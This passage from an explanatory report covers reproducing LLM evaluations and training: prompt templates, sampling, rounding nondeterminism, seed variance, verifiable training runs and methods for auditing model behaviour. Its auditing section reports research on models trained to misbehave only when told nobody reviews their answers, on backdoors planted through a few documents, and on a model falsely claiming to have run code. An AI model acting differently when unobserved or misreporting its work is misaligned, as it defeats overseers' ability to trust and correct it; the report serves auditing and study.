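The template also changes what models write about themselves. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, gave eight chat models prompts such as "What does it feel like to be you?", repeating each prompt ten times. Disclaimers, such as a statement that the model is only a language model, appeared in 53% of answers with the template and 36% without it. Descriptions of feelings or experiences appeared in 1% of answers with the template and 15% without it. All eight models shifted in the same direction, though the study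 used only ten prompts of this kind and no model above 9 billion parameters. Researchers who quote a model's statements about its inner life should say which prompt format they used.

Evaluation code may also treat models differently in ways the paper doesn't mention. The code that Westerhoff and colleagues were reproducing adds a system message for the Qwen2.5 models, uses the template without a system message for Qwen3-8B, and uses no template for Llama 3.2 3B. The surest check is to print the full text that each model receives, including the markers.

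### Sampling settings and length limits

At each step the model gives every token a score zᵢ, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Lowering the temperature, T, makes the top-scoring token more likely to be picked. If the only two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. At T = 0, software always picks the top token, which is called greedy decoding. Many evaluations also set a top-p value. With a top-p of 0.95, software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 95% and drops the rest.

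The length limit can affect scores far more than either setting. On the second-hardest of Westerhoff and colleagues' five levels of maths questions, Qwen3-32B scored 16.6% with a limit of 50 tokens, 57.6% with 512 and 70.6% with 1,024. Counting how many answers reach the limit is a useful check before looking for subtler causes.

### Extracting and grading the answer

Grading software first has to find the final answer in a model's output. In the work that Westerhoff and colleagues reproduced, the prompt showed the required format as a box containing the word ANSWER. Qwen3-8B copied this placeholder in 43.8% of its outputs, and the grader marked all of them wrong. Adding one worked example ("What is 1+1?") raised its accuracy from 22.1% to 33.7%. The same example raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 0.1% to 22.6%, because that model had almost never produced a box without it.

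These failures explain the original study's main result. That study trained a small network, called a router, to choose which of a model's layers to skip or repeat for each question, and reported higher accuracy. Westerhoff and colleagues found that the router helped only where the prompt had broken the answer format, and that changing the layers in the same way for every question helped more. In their own setup, with a prompt that fixed the format, the router's first choice was always to run the layers as usual.

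The team also couldn't reproduce all of the original scores for the unmodified models. Their results matched the published scores for Llama 3.2 3B, but matched at only some difficulty levels for two Qwen models and at none for Qwen2.5-3B. When the team used the chat template, as the released code does, all three Qwen models scored below the published results at every level. Some of the mismatch may come from the test questions, which the team had to reconstruct.

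A quick way to catch such problems is to read 50 outputs that the software marked wrong and count how many contain the right answer.

### Rounding and the order of addition

If all these settings match and the answers still differ, the cause may be numerical. Most people run models in BF16, a 16-bit format that can represent numbers between 1 and 2 only in steps of about 0.0078. Because results are rounded to fit the format, the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

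A model adds up thousands of numbers for each value it computes, and a GPU splits these sums among its cores. The split depends on the software version, the type and number of GPUs, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together).

As with compressed copies, these small differences matter mainly when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picks a different word in each run, and the outputs diverge from there.

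Longer answers are more likely to change when an evaluation is re-run. If the top token changes once in 10,000 tokens on average, the change affects 1% of 100-token answers and 77% of answers with 14,628 tokens, the average length during Olmo 3's reinforcement learning.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 runs, in points. FP16 is a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16, and FP32 is a 32-bit format.

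| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH-500, BF16 | MATH-500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The two DeepSeek models' scores vary most because these models reason at length. A standard deviation of 9.15 points equals almost three of the 30 AIME questions. Scores on MATH-500 are steadier mainly because gains and losses cancel out over 500 questions. Even so, with BF16, more than 90% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's MATH-500 answers diverged somewhere between runs, compared with 2.2% with FP32.

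FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. An alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverge.

### Batch size and deterministic software

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains the changing order of addition better than Yuan and colleagues do, who attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result every time, even though its cores work in parallel. A user's results vary because the server processes each request together with other people's, and it may divide the sums differently for a small batch than for a large one. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the changes look random to them.

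The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant software, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

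This software was slow at first. A job that took 26 seconds with vLLM, a popular program for running models, took 55 seconds in the deterministic version and 42 after an improvement. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs deterministic output can cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. Newer methods are faster. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to controlled shapes so it can keep using the fast standard software, and gets 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant software. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fixes only the few batch-dependent values that determine which calculation method the software picks, and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes.

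Researchers shouldn't assume that a deterministic mode works for their model. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the modes in vLLM and a similar program, SGLang. They computed the same next-token scores under varying conditions, such as different batch sizes or with the prompt cut into pieces, and counted how many of 784 comparisons matched in every bit:

| Software | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
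|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 784 | 209 |
| SGLang, default | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 784 | 291 |
| Vosti, the team's own program | 784 | 784 |

The vLLM and SGLang results are for one method of computing attention, FlashAttention 3. With another method, SGLang's deterministic mode matched only 402 times even on Llama. Many of these mismatches would be too small to change a token. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) report that the number of GPUs can also change greedy outputs, and they wrote software that prevents this.

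Determinism makes a score repeatable but not more accurate, because the score still rests on one of the many answers the model could have written under slightly different conditions. Repeatability is useful for checking whether two setups are identical. To judge how good a model is, it is better to sample many answers and average the results, which reduces the effect of rounding and other random variation. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers per AIME question from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, the standard deviation of its average score across six setups was 1.7 points. With 64 answers per question, it was 0.4 points.

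### Differences between hosts

Hosting companies choose their own software, precision, template and length limits, and any of these can make the same open-weight model score differently on two hosts. Hung chose four open-weight models for *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) so that others could repeat the study, but queried all of them through hosted services. A few early queries to Llama 4 Maverick went to a copy in FP8, an 8-bit format, before Hung switched to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other hosts.

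Some queries to Qwen3-235B-A22B went to a version labelled Instruct-2507. Hung treats the two as having the same weights, but Alibaba uses that label for models it has retuned, as it did with the 4B model. The request for Mistral's model used a name ending in "latest". Hung recorded which version that was, but the same request may reach a different one later.

Before combining results from two hosts, a researcher should send the same few hundred questions to both and compare the scores and answer lengths. If the model is small enough to run locally, the researcher can avoid differences between hosts by downloading the weights.

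### Is a two-question lead meaningful?

Olmo 3.1 32B Think, the version with three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, scores 78.1 on AIME 2025. Suppose another model scores 70.9. The test has 30 questions, so the 7.2-point lead is about two questions.

If the questions are a random sample of competition problems and each model attempts each question once, the standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p) / n). That gives 7.6 points for the first model and 8.3 for the second. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 11 points, which is larger than the lead.

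Both scores must be averages over several attempts, because a single attempt at 30 questions can only give a multiple of 3.3. Repeated attempts reduce the error from luck but not the error from the choice of questions. If a model always solves 20 of the questions and has a 34% chance of solving each of the other 10, its average is 78%. With one attempt per question, luck contributes a standard error of 5.0 points and the choice of questions contributes 5.7, for a total of 7.6. With 32 attempts, the error from luck falls to 5.0 / √32 = 0.9 points, but the error from the choice of questions stays at 5.7. If the model always solved some questions and never solved the others, the whole error of about 8 points would come from the choice of questions, and repeated attempts wouldn't reduce it.

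The choice of questions doesn't matter to someone who only wants to reproduce a score, since both runs use the same 30. In the example, the gap between two runs with 32 attempts per question has a standard error of a little over 1 point, so a gap of 4 points suggests that the setups differ. With one attempt per question, the standard error is 7 points, so a gap of 4 could easily be chance.

Comparing two models question by question helps because a hard set of questions lowers both scores. Suppose two models attempt 30 questions once each. Both solve 20, neither solves 6, the first alone solves 3 and the second alone solves 1, so the first leads by 23 to 21. The paired standard error of this difference is 6.6 percentage points, compared with 11.4 if the researcher ignores the pairing. The lead is still weak evidence that the first model is better, because the models differ on only four questions,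 and chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 3 to 1 in 62.5% of cases. To bring that figure below 5%, the models would have to differ on at least six questions, even if the first model won them all, which would be a lead of 20 points.

With several attempts per question, the researcher can subtract one model's success rate from the other's on each question, then divide the standard deviation of the 30 differences by √30 to get the standard error of the mean difference. Using more questions helps most. Westerhoff and colleagues compared prompts on the same 10,000 questions and could detect a drop of only 1.2 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

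### What to report

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Where the files came from, revision, precision, any compression |
| Prompt | One complete example as the model received it, with template, system message and worked examples |
| Sampling | Temperature, top-p, length limit, attempts per question, random seeds |
| Scoring | Extraction and grading code, share of answers cut off, share with no answer found |
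| Software | Names and versions of the testing program and the program that ran the model, any deterministic mode |
| Hardware | Type and number of GPUs, batch size |
| Host, if any | Company, exact model name in the request, dates |
| Uncertainty | Number of questions, standard error, and whether it covers the attempts, the choice of questions or both |
| Outputs | Every answer and its grade |

Most of this fits in a short appendix. In a few lines, Mosolova and Seddah state that they ran each model once with the template and once without, at a batch size of 16 and with no worked examples, and give the versions of their two main programs. The full outputs take up more space but are the most useful item on the list, because other researchers can use them to find format failures, regrade the answers and make a paired comparison with a new model.

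## Repeating the training

Re-running an evaluation takes a few GPUs and at most a few days. Repeating the training can take hundreds of GPUs for weeks, and even with the same data and code it usually produces a slightly different model. This difference hardly matters if the goal is just a model of similar quality, but it matters a lot when checking for hidden training data.

### Three aims

An auditor who wants proof that a developer used only the declared data needs identical parameters, because any mismatch could come from something undeclared. A team that wants to build on a recipe needs only a model with similar behaviour. A researcher who has read that some data source improves reasoning wants to know whether the same conclusion holds again, perhaps in another model altogether. Each aim requires the developer to release different things:

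| | Identical parameters | Similar behaviour | Same conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Every token, in training order | The mixture, with its repeats | The data whose effect is in question |
| Code | The exact version, down to the arithmetic routines | Working training code | Code for the comparison and the tests |
| Configuration | Every setting | Every setting | The settings that differ between the compared models |
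| Random seeds | All of them, and the random number generator | Scores from several seeds, to show the normal spread | Results for each seed |
| Software and hardware | Exact versions, type and number of GPUs | Main programs and precision | Main programs and precision |
| Checkpoints | Regular ones, with the optimizer's state | The last one of each stage | One per seed |

A seed is the number from which software generates its random choices, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data.

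Outsiders can sometimes check a conclusion without training anything. For *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, anyone can recompute the statistics from the released results in minutes, re-run the measurements on the released models, or retrain a model in about 12 to 17 hours on one GPU. But only the models from one seed are public, so re-running the measurements on them can't show whether the result holds across seeds.

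### Why the same recipe gives different parameters

As in inference, the order in which a GPU adds numbers affects the rounding. In training, the effect carries over to later steps because each update starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Fixing the seed doesn't prevent this. In *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), stable runs with the same seed and configuration still ended with losses up to about 0.02 apart.

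Even when a fully open developer publishes everything it has, others may not be able to repeat the training exactly. Ai2 moved the pretraining of Olmo 3 32B from 512 to 1,024 GPUs after 9.5 days and restarted it after crashes, so an exact repeat would need the same changes at the same steps. Reinforcement learning is even harder to repeat. In Olmo 3's system, some GPUs generate answers while others train the model, and the generating GPUs receive new parameters in the middle of an answer. The speed of each GPU partly determines which answers end up in the same batch, so a short network delay can change what the model learns next.

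Training also depends on human judgments that nobody can repeat exactly. Ettinger and colleagues chose among post-training checkpoints partly with "vibe tests", in which they judged a model's answers by eye. An outsider can copy their choice, but might have chosen a different checkpoint when judging the same answers.

These small differences can grow into visible ones. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model two more times from its original seed. The finished models differed in which test requests they refused almost as much as models from different seeds did. The correlation was 0.844 for the same seed and 0.814 for different seeds, compared with 0.985 for models that shared a pretraining run.

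Controlling only one source of randomness doesn't reduce the variation in final loss between training runs by much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured this variation among small models, with five models per condition. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the initial parameters and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial parameters varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied.

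Good records are still worth keeping, because they rule out larger mistakes. For each training run, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project on historical Polish, stores the seed, full configuration, software environment, and fingerprints of the data, tokenizer and training script. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) lists the versions of all 129 software packages but doesn't guarantee an exact repeat. It reports results from three seeds for each version of the model.

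### A run that outsiders can check exactly

OPEN-1B, which the company Gensyn released in September 2026, is a base model whose training anyone can check bit for bit. It has 1.61 billion parameters and trained on 400 billion tokens. Many programs have a deterministic mode that gives the same result each time on the same machine. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, needed the same result on different machines, including NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors and Apple chips. Their software library, RepOps, removes four causes of disagreement:

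- **Sums.** RepOps adds numbers in one fixed order on all hardware.
- **Multiplying and adding.** Some hardware rounds a × b + c once, at the end, and some also rounds after the multiplication. RepOps always rounds twice.
- **Tiny numbers.** Apple GPUs turn the very smallest numbers into zero, so RepOps does this everywhere.
- **Random numbers.** RepOps computes the random number at position i directly from the seed and i, so it doesn't matter how the hardware divides the work.

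The data order must not depend on the hardware either. The seed and the list of data files determine a single sequence of text windows, W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on. With R GPUs, window Wₘ goes to GPU number m mod R. Window W₆₀ goes to GPU 12 in a cluster of 48 and to GPU 4 in a cluster of 8, but it belongs to the same training step in both.

Gensyn published a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. A hash is a short fingerprint, here of the data, parameters, optimizer state and gradients (the changes that each batch suggests for the parameters). To check a step, an auditor uses one machine to do the work of all 48 GPUs in turn:

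1. Load the parameters and optimizer state from before the step.
2. Rebuild the batch, which is about 4.7 million tokens for most of the run.
3. Compute each GPU's gradients and add them in the order that the cluster used.
4. Update the parameters and compare the hash with the published one.

If the developer had substituted a different document, the hashes wouldn't match. Parameters can't be recovered from a hash, so an auditor checking a step between two checkpoints also has to replay the steps before it.

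A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 H100 GPUs, equivalent to about 22 minutes on one H100. Replaying the whole run on one would take more than three and a half years, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check different steps. The proof is complete only when they have covered every step. If auditors replayed a random 1% of the steps, they would have a 1% chance of catching a developer who tampered with one step and a 63% chance of catching one who tampered with 100. Even a little tampering could matter, because a few documents may be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

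The main drawback of RepOps is its speed. On the same 48 GPUs, ordinary PyTorch processes 1.14 million tokens per second and RepOps 217,500, which is about five times slower. Hashing at every step, as in the real run, lowers this further to 169,400 tokens per second, 6.7 times slower than ordinary PyTorch. The run took 27.8 days of training, which would cost about $64,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

Gensyn also used 8-bit arithmetic for most of the calculations to save time, and the final loss differed by about 0.2 from that of a 16-bit run on the same data. OPEN-1B averages 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B after its pretraining. OLMo 2 had ten times as much training data, so making the training reproducible doesn't by itself explain the gap.

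The audit covers pretraining only, and there is no chat version. It can prove that the declared data produced the parameters, but not that the data is harmless, so a document an attacker planted on the public web would pass. Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps as proprietary, so auditors who can't inspect the library would have to trust the developer's own software to check the developer's model.

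### What a full run costs

Training Olmo 3 32B Think took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. That is 1.38 million GPU-hours, or $2.75 million at $2 an hour. Ettinger and colleagues break the time down:

| Stage | Time | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.5 days, then 35 days | 512, then 1,024 |
| Midtraining | 1.5 days | Two runs on 512 each |
| Long-context extension | About 1 day | 1,024 |
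| SFT | About 2 days, with testing | Four runs on 256 each |
| DPO | Several days, because the cluster was unstable | 64 per run |
| Reinforcement learning | About 5 days | 224 |

The $2.75 million excludes the experiments the team ran, on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, to develop the recipe. It also excludes the finished 7B models, the 32B Instruct model, data preparation and salaries. The extra 21 days of reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think took another 113,000 GPU-hours, worth about $226,000.

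Someone repeating the run could also save money. The figure includes the cost of the whole cluster throughout, although the first 9.5 days of pretraining used only half of it. The team also tried four learning rates for SFT, but a repeat could use only the ones Ai2 chose.

Better software can reduce the cost further. Ai2 repeated the 7B Think model's 15-day reinforcement learning in 6 days, partly because the GPUs generating answers no longer stopped to receive new parameters. The repeat also reproduced the model's behaviour, though the original team ran it and used a slightly different training objective.

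### Cheap models and rebuilt recipes

A small base model now costs far less. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, trained models with about 2 billion parameters on RTX 5090s, which are consumer graphics cards:

| | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 919 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| GPU-hours | 14,262 | 22,514 |
| Cost | $4,370 | $6,890 |
| Average over 15 benchmarks | Above Qwen2-1.5B | Close to Qwen2.5-1.5B |

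Olmo 3 32B cost 400 times as much as the longer Puro-2B run and used roughly 63 times as much computation for pretraining. Most of the remaining cost difference comes from the price of a GPU-hour, which is about 31 cents for Puro-2B and $2 for Olmo. Luo and colleagues count only active training time, and an investment firm provided the GPUs, so a laboratory that has to buy and house its own could pay more.

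Puro-2B matches Qwen2-1.5B's average score with a different training recipe. The Puro-2B team chose its own training data because Alibaba never published Qwen2's, and it used a newer architecture and optimizer. The result shows what a small laboratory can achieve in 2026, but it does not show how Alibaba achieved its scores or how much it spent.

Luo and colleagues released their data, code, weights and checkpoints, so another team can start from the end of the first phase and repeat the second for $2,500 to $5,000. This makes controlled experiments affordable. Luo and colleagues compared two versions of the second phase, one with shuffled data and one that put better data later and averaged several checkpoints. After the same fine-tuning on maths, the latter scored higher on GSM8K in repeated runs.

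Open-R1 tried to reproduce the training of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025 with a report on the training, but without the data or training code. Hugging Face started Open-R1 within days. Distillation was the easiest part to reproduce. The project generated new reasoning examples with R1, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on them did about as well as DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size.

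The project also released code for the reinforcement learning but didn't use it to train a new model of R1's size from DeepSeek's base model. Open-R1 therefore showed that other people can pass R1's skills on to other models once they have R1, but not that DeepSeek's report contains enough detail to create R1.

### When the teacher is gone

Stanford trained Alpaca on 52,000 answers from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI withdrew in January 2024. Researchers can still download those answers and train on them, but they can't generate them again. They also can't collect text-davinci-003's answers to the same questions in another language, or find out whether an odd behavior in Alpaca came from text-davinci-003 or from the wording of the prompts.

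The same could happen to the parts of Olmo 3 that relied on GPT-4.1, which is available only as long as OpenAI offers it. GPT-4.1 wrote the tests used to decide which of QwQ-32B's Python answers were good enough for SFT, and it rewrote some of the chat prompts for reinforcement learning. Ai2 has published the resulting data, so the training itself doesn't need GPT-4.1. DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and the Qwen3 models, which were also used to make the data, are open-weight, so researchers who keep a copy can always generate similar data.

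A judge model in reinforcement learning has to score answers that don't exist until the training runs, so if a hosted judge disappears, nobody can repeat that stage even with all the published data. Ai2 avoided this by running its own copy of Qwen3 32B as the judge.

Some developers don't even name their teacher models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek, partly on maths questions from an Open-R1 dataset. They say only that two commercial models from one family wrote much of the reasoning, so outsiders can't repeat that step even while the models are still on sale. Their filter, which kept only reasoning that reached the known answer (typically 60% to 95% of it), is easier to reuse. Other researchers could apply it to a new teacher's output to test whether the conclusion depends on the teacher.

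### How much results vary between seeds

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also trained one version of their model three times, changing only the seed. They used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the parameters, on a Qwen model with about 36 billion parameters:

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Greek share of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
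| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 100% |

The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect of data or recipe the researchers had measured, and they dropped five conclusions. The weak run often left out the answer line that the grader looks for, so some of the gap may reflect formatting rather than reasoning. All three runs reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning ranged from 132 to 152 words. The choice of seed could therefore have changed the conclusion of a study of the model's accuracy, but not of a study of its language.

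The number of runs that each recipe needs depends on the standard deviation between seeds, σ, and the difference that the researcher wants to detect, Δ:

n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

For a 90% chance of detecting a real difference of 3.2 points at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about 40 runs per recipe if σ = 4.4, as in the Greek experiment, and two or three if σ = 1. But three runs are too few to estimate σ well. The 95% interval for σ in the Greek experiment is 2.3 to 27.7.

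Results have varied much less in other experiments. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning on code with three seeds and found a standard deviation of at most about 0.5 points for 32B models and 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7B models. In *MLToolBench* (2026), a new reward method beat a simpler one by 68.7% to 47.9% on familiar kinds of task and by 48.0% to 43.0% on new ones. The standard deviations were 1 point or less, so even the 5-point lead on new tasks is convincing.

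An average can also vary less than the individual scores it combines. Liu and colleagues ran the second stage of Instella's pretraining with three random seeds and got averages of 65.5, 65.8 and 65.6. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the same models scored 76.2, 77.8 and 73.5.

Sensitivity to the seed also varies with the training method. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated five post-training sequences on three models with different seeds and measured how far the models adopted one political party's positions. The spread between seeds was about six times as large in the most variable combination of model and sequence as in the least variable. DPO generally reduced the spread, but the reduction didn't always last when reinforcement learning followed.

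A statistically significant result from one training run can disappear in the next. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two rewards on a measure of behavioural dependence. With one reward, the three seeds gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was significant on its own, but one had the opposite sign. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), more training data seemed to improve a 7B model steadily, and one of the steps was significant, but three new seeds showed no effect of data size. A significance test on the questions shows whether this particular model would do better on similar questions. Testing whether the recipe would produce a better model again requires more training runs. A team that has enough compute for twelve runs will usually learn more from training two recipes six times each than from training twelve recipes once each.

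## Auditing a model's behaviour

An auditor starts with a finished model and tries to find out what it does, including things its developer didn't mention or didn't know about. What they can try depends on what the developer released:

| What the auditor has | What they can do | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted service | Send prompts and grade the answers | Filters and hidden instructions are hard to tell apart from the model |
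| The weights | Test a fixed copy, read and change its activations, train it further | A behaviour may appear only in situations nobody tried |
| Earlier checkpoints too | Compare the model before and after tuning | Broad tuning may leave no readable trace |
| The training data too | Search for the text behind an answer | A matching text may have had no effect |

### Testing a fixed copy

The auditor writes prompts that should bring out a behaviour and similar ones that shouldn't, samples several answers to each, grades them, and does the same with another model for comparison. If a behaviour never appears in 1,000 independent answers, its rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 0.3%, because a behaviour with that rate would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. This estimate doesn't apply to other kinds of prompt, and a model may behave differently when a prompt looks like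 a test.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built models that pass such tests. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system message indicated that nobody would review the answers. Given this cue, one version stopped warning users about obvious dangers, for example. Each version had a control that always behaved well. The team tried ten standard ways of provoking the bad behaviour without the cue, such as writing the first words of the model's answer for it, and sampled 100 answers per method from each model. The bad behaviour appeared about as often in the controls as in the models trained to misbehave.

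Anyone with the weights can also test how easily a model learns the behaviour. The auditor trains a small random share of the parameters on blatant examples, then repeats the training with all of them:

R = score after partial training / score after full training

A value of R near 1 suggests that the behaviour was already in the model. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the team trained 5% of a LoRA adapter. R was 0.64 for claiming to have run code that the model hadn't run, and 0 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs. An earlier large-scale search for prompts had found only the false claims about running code in this model.

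The auditor has to guess the behaviour before testing for it. Some behaviours are also easier to learn than others, so R means little without controls. The share of parameters matters too, because the model learns nothing if it is too small and every model learns if it is too large. When the team had no control models for comparison, the test failed for one of the five planted behaviours, which was leaving a task half done. The team also hasn't compared the test with other methods in a realistic audit.

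### Comparing a model before and after tuning

With earlier checkpoints, an auditor can run the same tests on each one, which is how researchers traced much of Olmo 3's sycophancy to DPO. Comparing activations goes further, because the auditor doesn't need to guess the behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, do this in four steps:

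1. Run 10,000 ordinary web texts through both models and record the middle layer's activations, h, for the first five tokens.
2. Average the difference at each position: δ = mean(h after tuning − h before tuning).
3. Convert δ into the tokens it makes more likely.
4. Add a multiple of δ to the tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated prompts. This is called steering, and here it exaggerates whatever the tuning added.

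One of their models was a Qwen2.5-7B trained on risky financial advice. The tokens for δ included "stocks", "options" and "investments", although the web texts were unrelated to finance. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model pitched high-growth stocks instead.

The team then gave the results to an agent running on GPT-5 and asked it what each of 33 models had been tuned for. A second model scored its answers from 1 to 5:

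| What the agent had | Broad aim right (2 or more) | Most details right (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 prompts to both models | 39% | 1% |
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |

An auditor should expect much worse results than these on a real chat model. All 33 models had narrow tuning, in which nearly every example concerns the same subject, and the team thinks the constant trace is a form of overfitting. Ordinary chat tuning left little or no trace. When the team mixed the tuning data with an equal amount of web text, the agents' average score never rose above 2. An auditor who finds nothing with this method therefore can't rule out problems in a model with broad post-training.

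### Reading activations without an earlier checkpoint

If the developer withheld the earlier checkpoints, an auditor can compare the model with another company's. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B. Their method rests on features, which are directions in the activations that tend to correspond to one subject or behaviour. From 100 million pairs of matching tokens, software learned a dictionary of 131,072 features and used a few of them at a time to approximate each model's activations:

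Llama's activations ≈ Σ fᵢaᵢ (shared and Llama-only features)

Qwen's activations ≈ Σ fᵢbᵢ (shared and Qwen-only features)

Here fᵢ is the strength of a feature, and aᵢ and bᵢ are its directions in the two models. A language model then described each one from the texts that activate it most, and the researchers steered with the features that looked concerning.

One Qwen-only feature concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but strengthening the feature produced propaganda and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. A Llama-only feature turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers found a feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. This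 finding is better evidence that the method can reveal something new, because earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political features.

Most features the method assigned to one model didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so each needs checking. The results also vary between runs. With three random seeds, the Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American one only twice. An auditor who trained the dictionary once could have concluded that only the Chinese model had a nationalist feature. The method also doesn't show where a feature came from.

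### Searching the training data

If the training data is public, an auditor can search it for text that an answer may have come from. Ai2's OLMoTrace tool finds long word-for-word matches between an answer and the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool takes about 4.5 seconds per answer, although the data for OLMo 2 32B Instruct contains 4.6 trillion tokens.

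Looking up a phrase is fast because Ai2 sorted the data in advance. The index lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that follows it, like a dictionary with an entry for every word of every document. Finding a phrase among the 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 comparisons, since each one halves the part of the list left to search.

In one example, OLMo writes "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair,". Suppose it continues "and it is one of the city's best-known sights." OLMoTrace then works as follows:

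1. **Find the longest matches.** Starting from each word in turn, it looks up the rest of the answer. The closest entries in the index share the longest opening with it. From "The", the match runs to "Fair,". The match from "space" also ends there, so it lies inside the first one and the software drops it.
2. **Keep the distinctive ones.** It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. If the five words of "it is one of the" each make up 1% of all text, the product is 10⁻¹⁰. If "1962", "World" and "Fair" each make up 0.001%, their product is 10⁻¹⁵, so a match of just those three words would rank ahead of the longer one.
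3. **Fetch documents.** It retrieves up to ten for each match.
4. **Merge** overlapping matches, and extracts from the same document.
5. **Rank the documents** by how closely their words fit the whole question and answer.

The user can then open the source and judge whether it is reliable. But Liu and colleagues warn that the match doesn't show that this document caused the answer. Many other documents give the same fact in different words, and the model might have written the same sentence without this one. In another example, OLMo works out that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, and the same line appears in its post-training data. Any model that can do the calculation might write that line. To show that a document mattered, a researcher would have to retrain the model without it and compare the answers.

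A sentence can also contain more than one match. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a biography of Celine Dion in which one match ends at "she won the 1988" and another begins at "Eurovision Song Contest". The two halves may come from different documents, and the model may have joined them itself.

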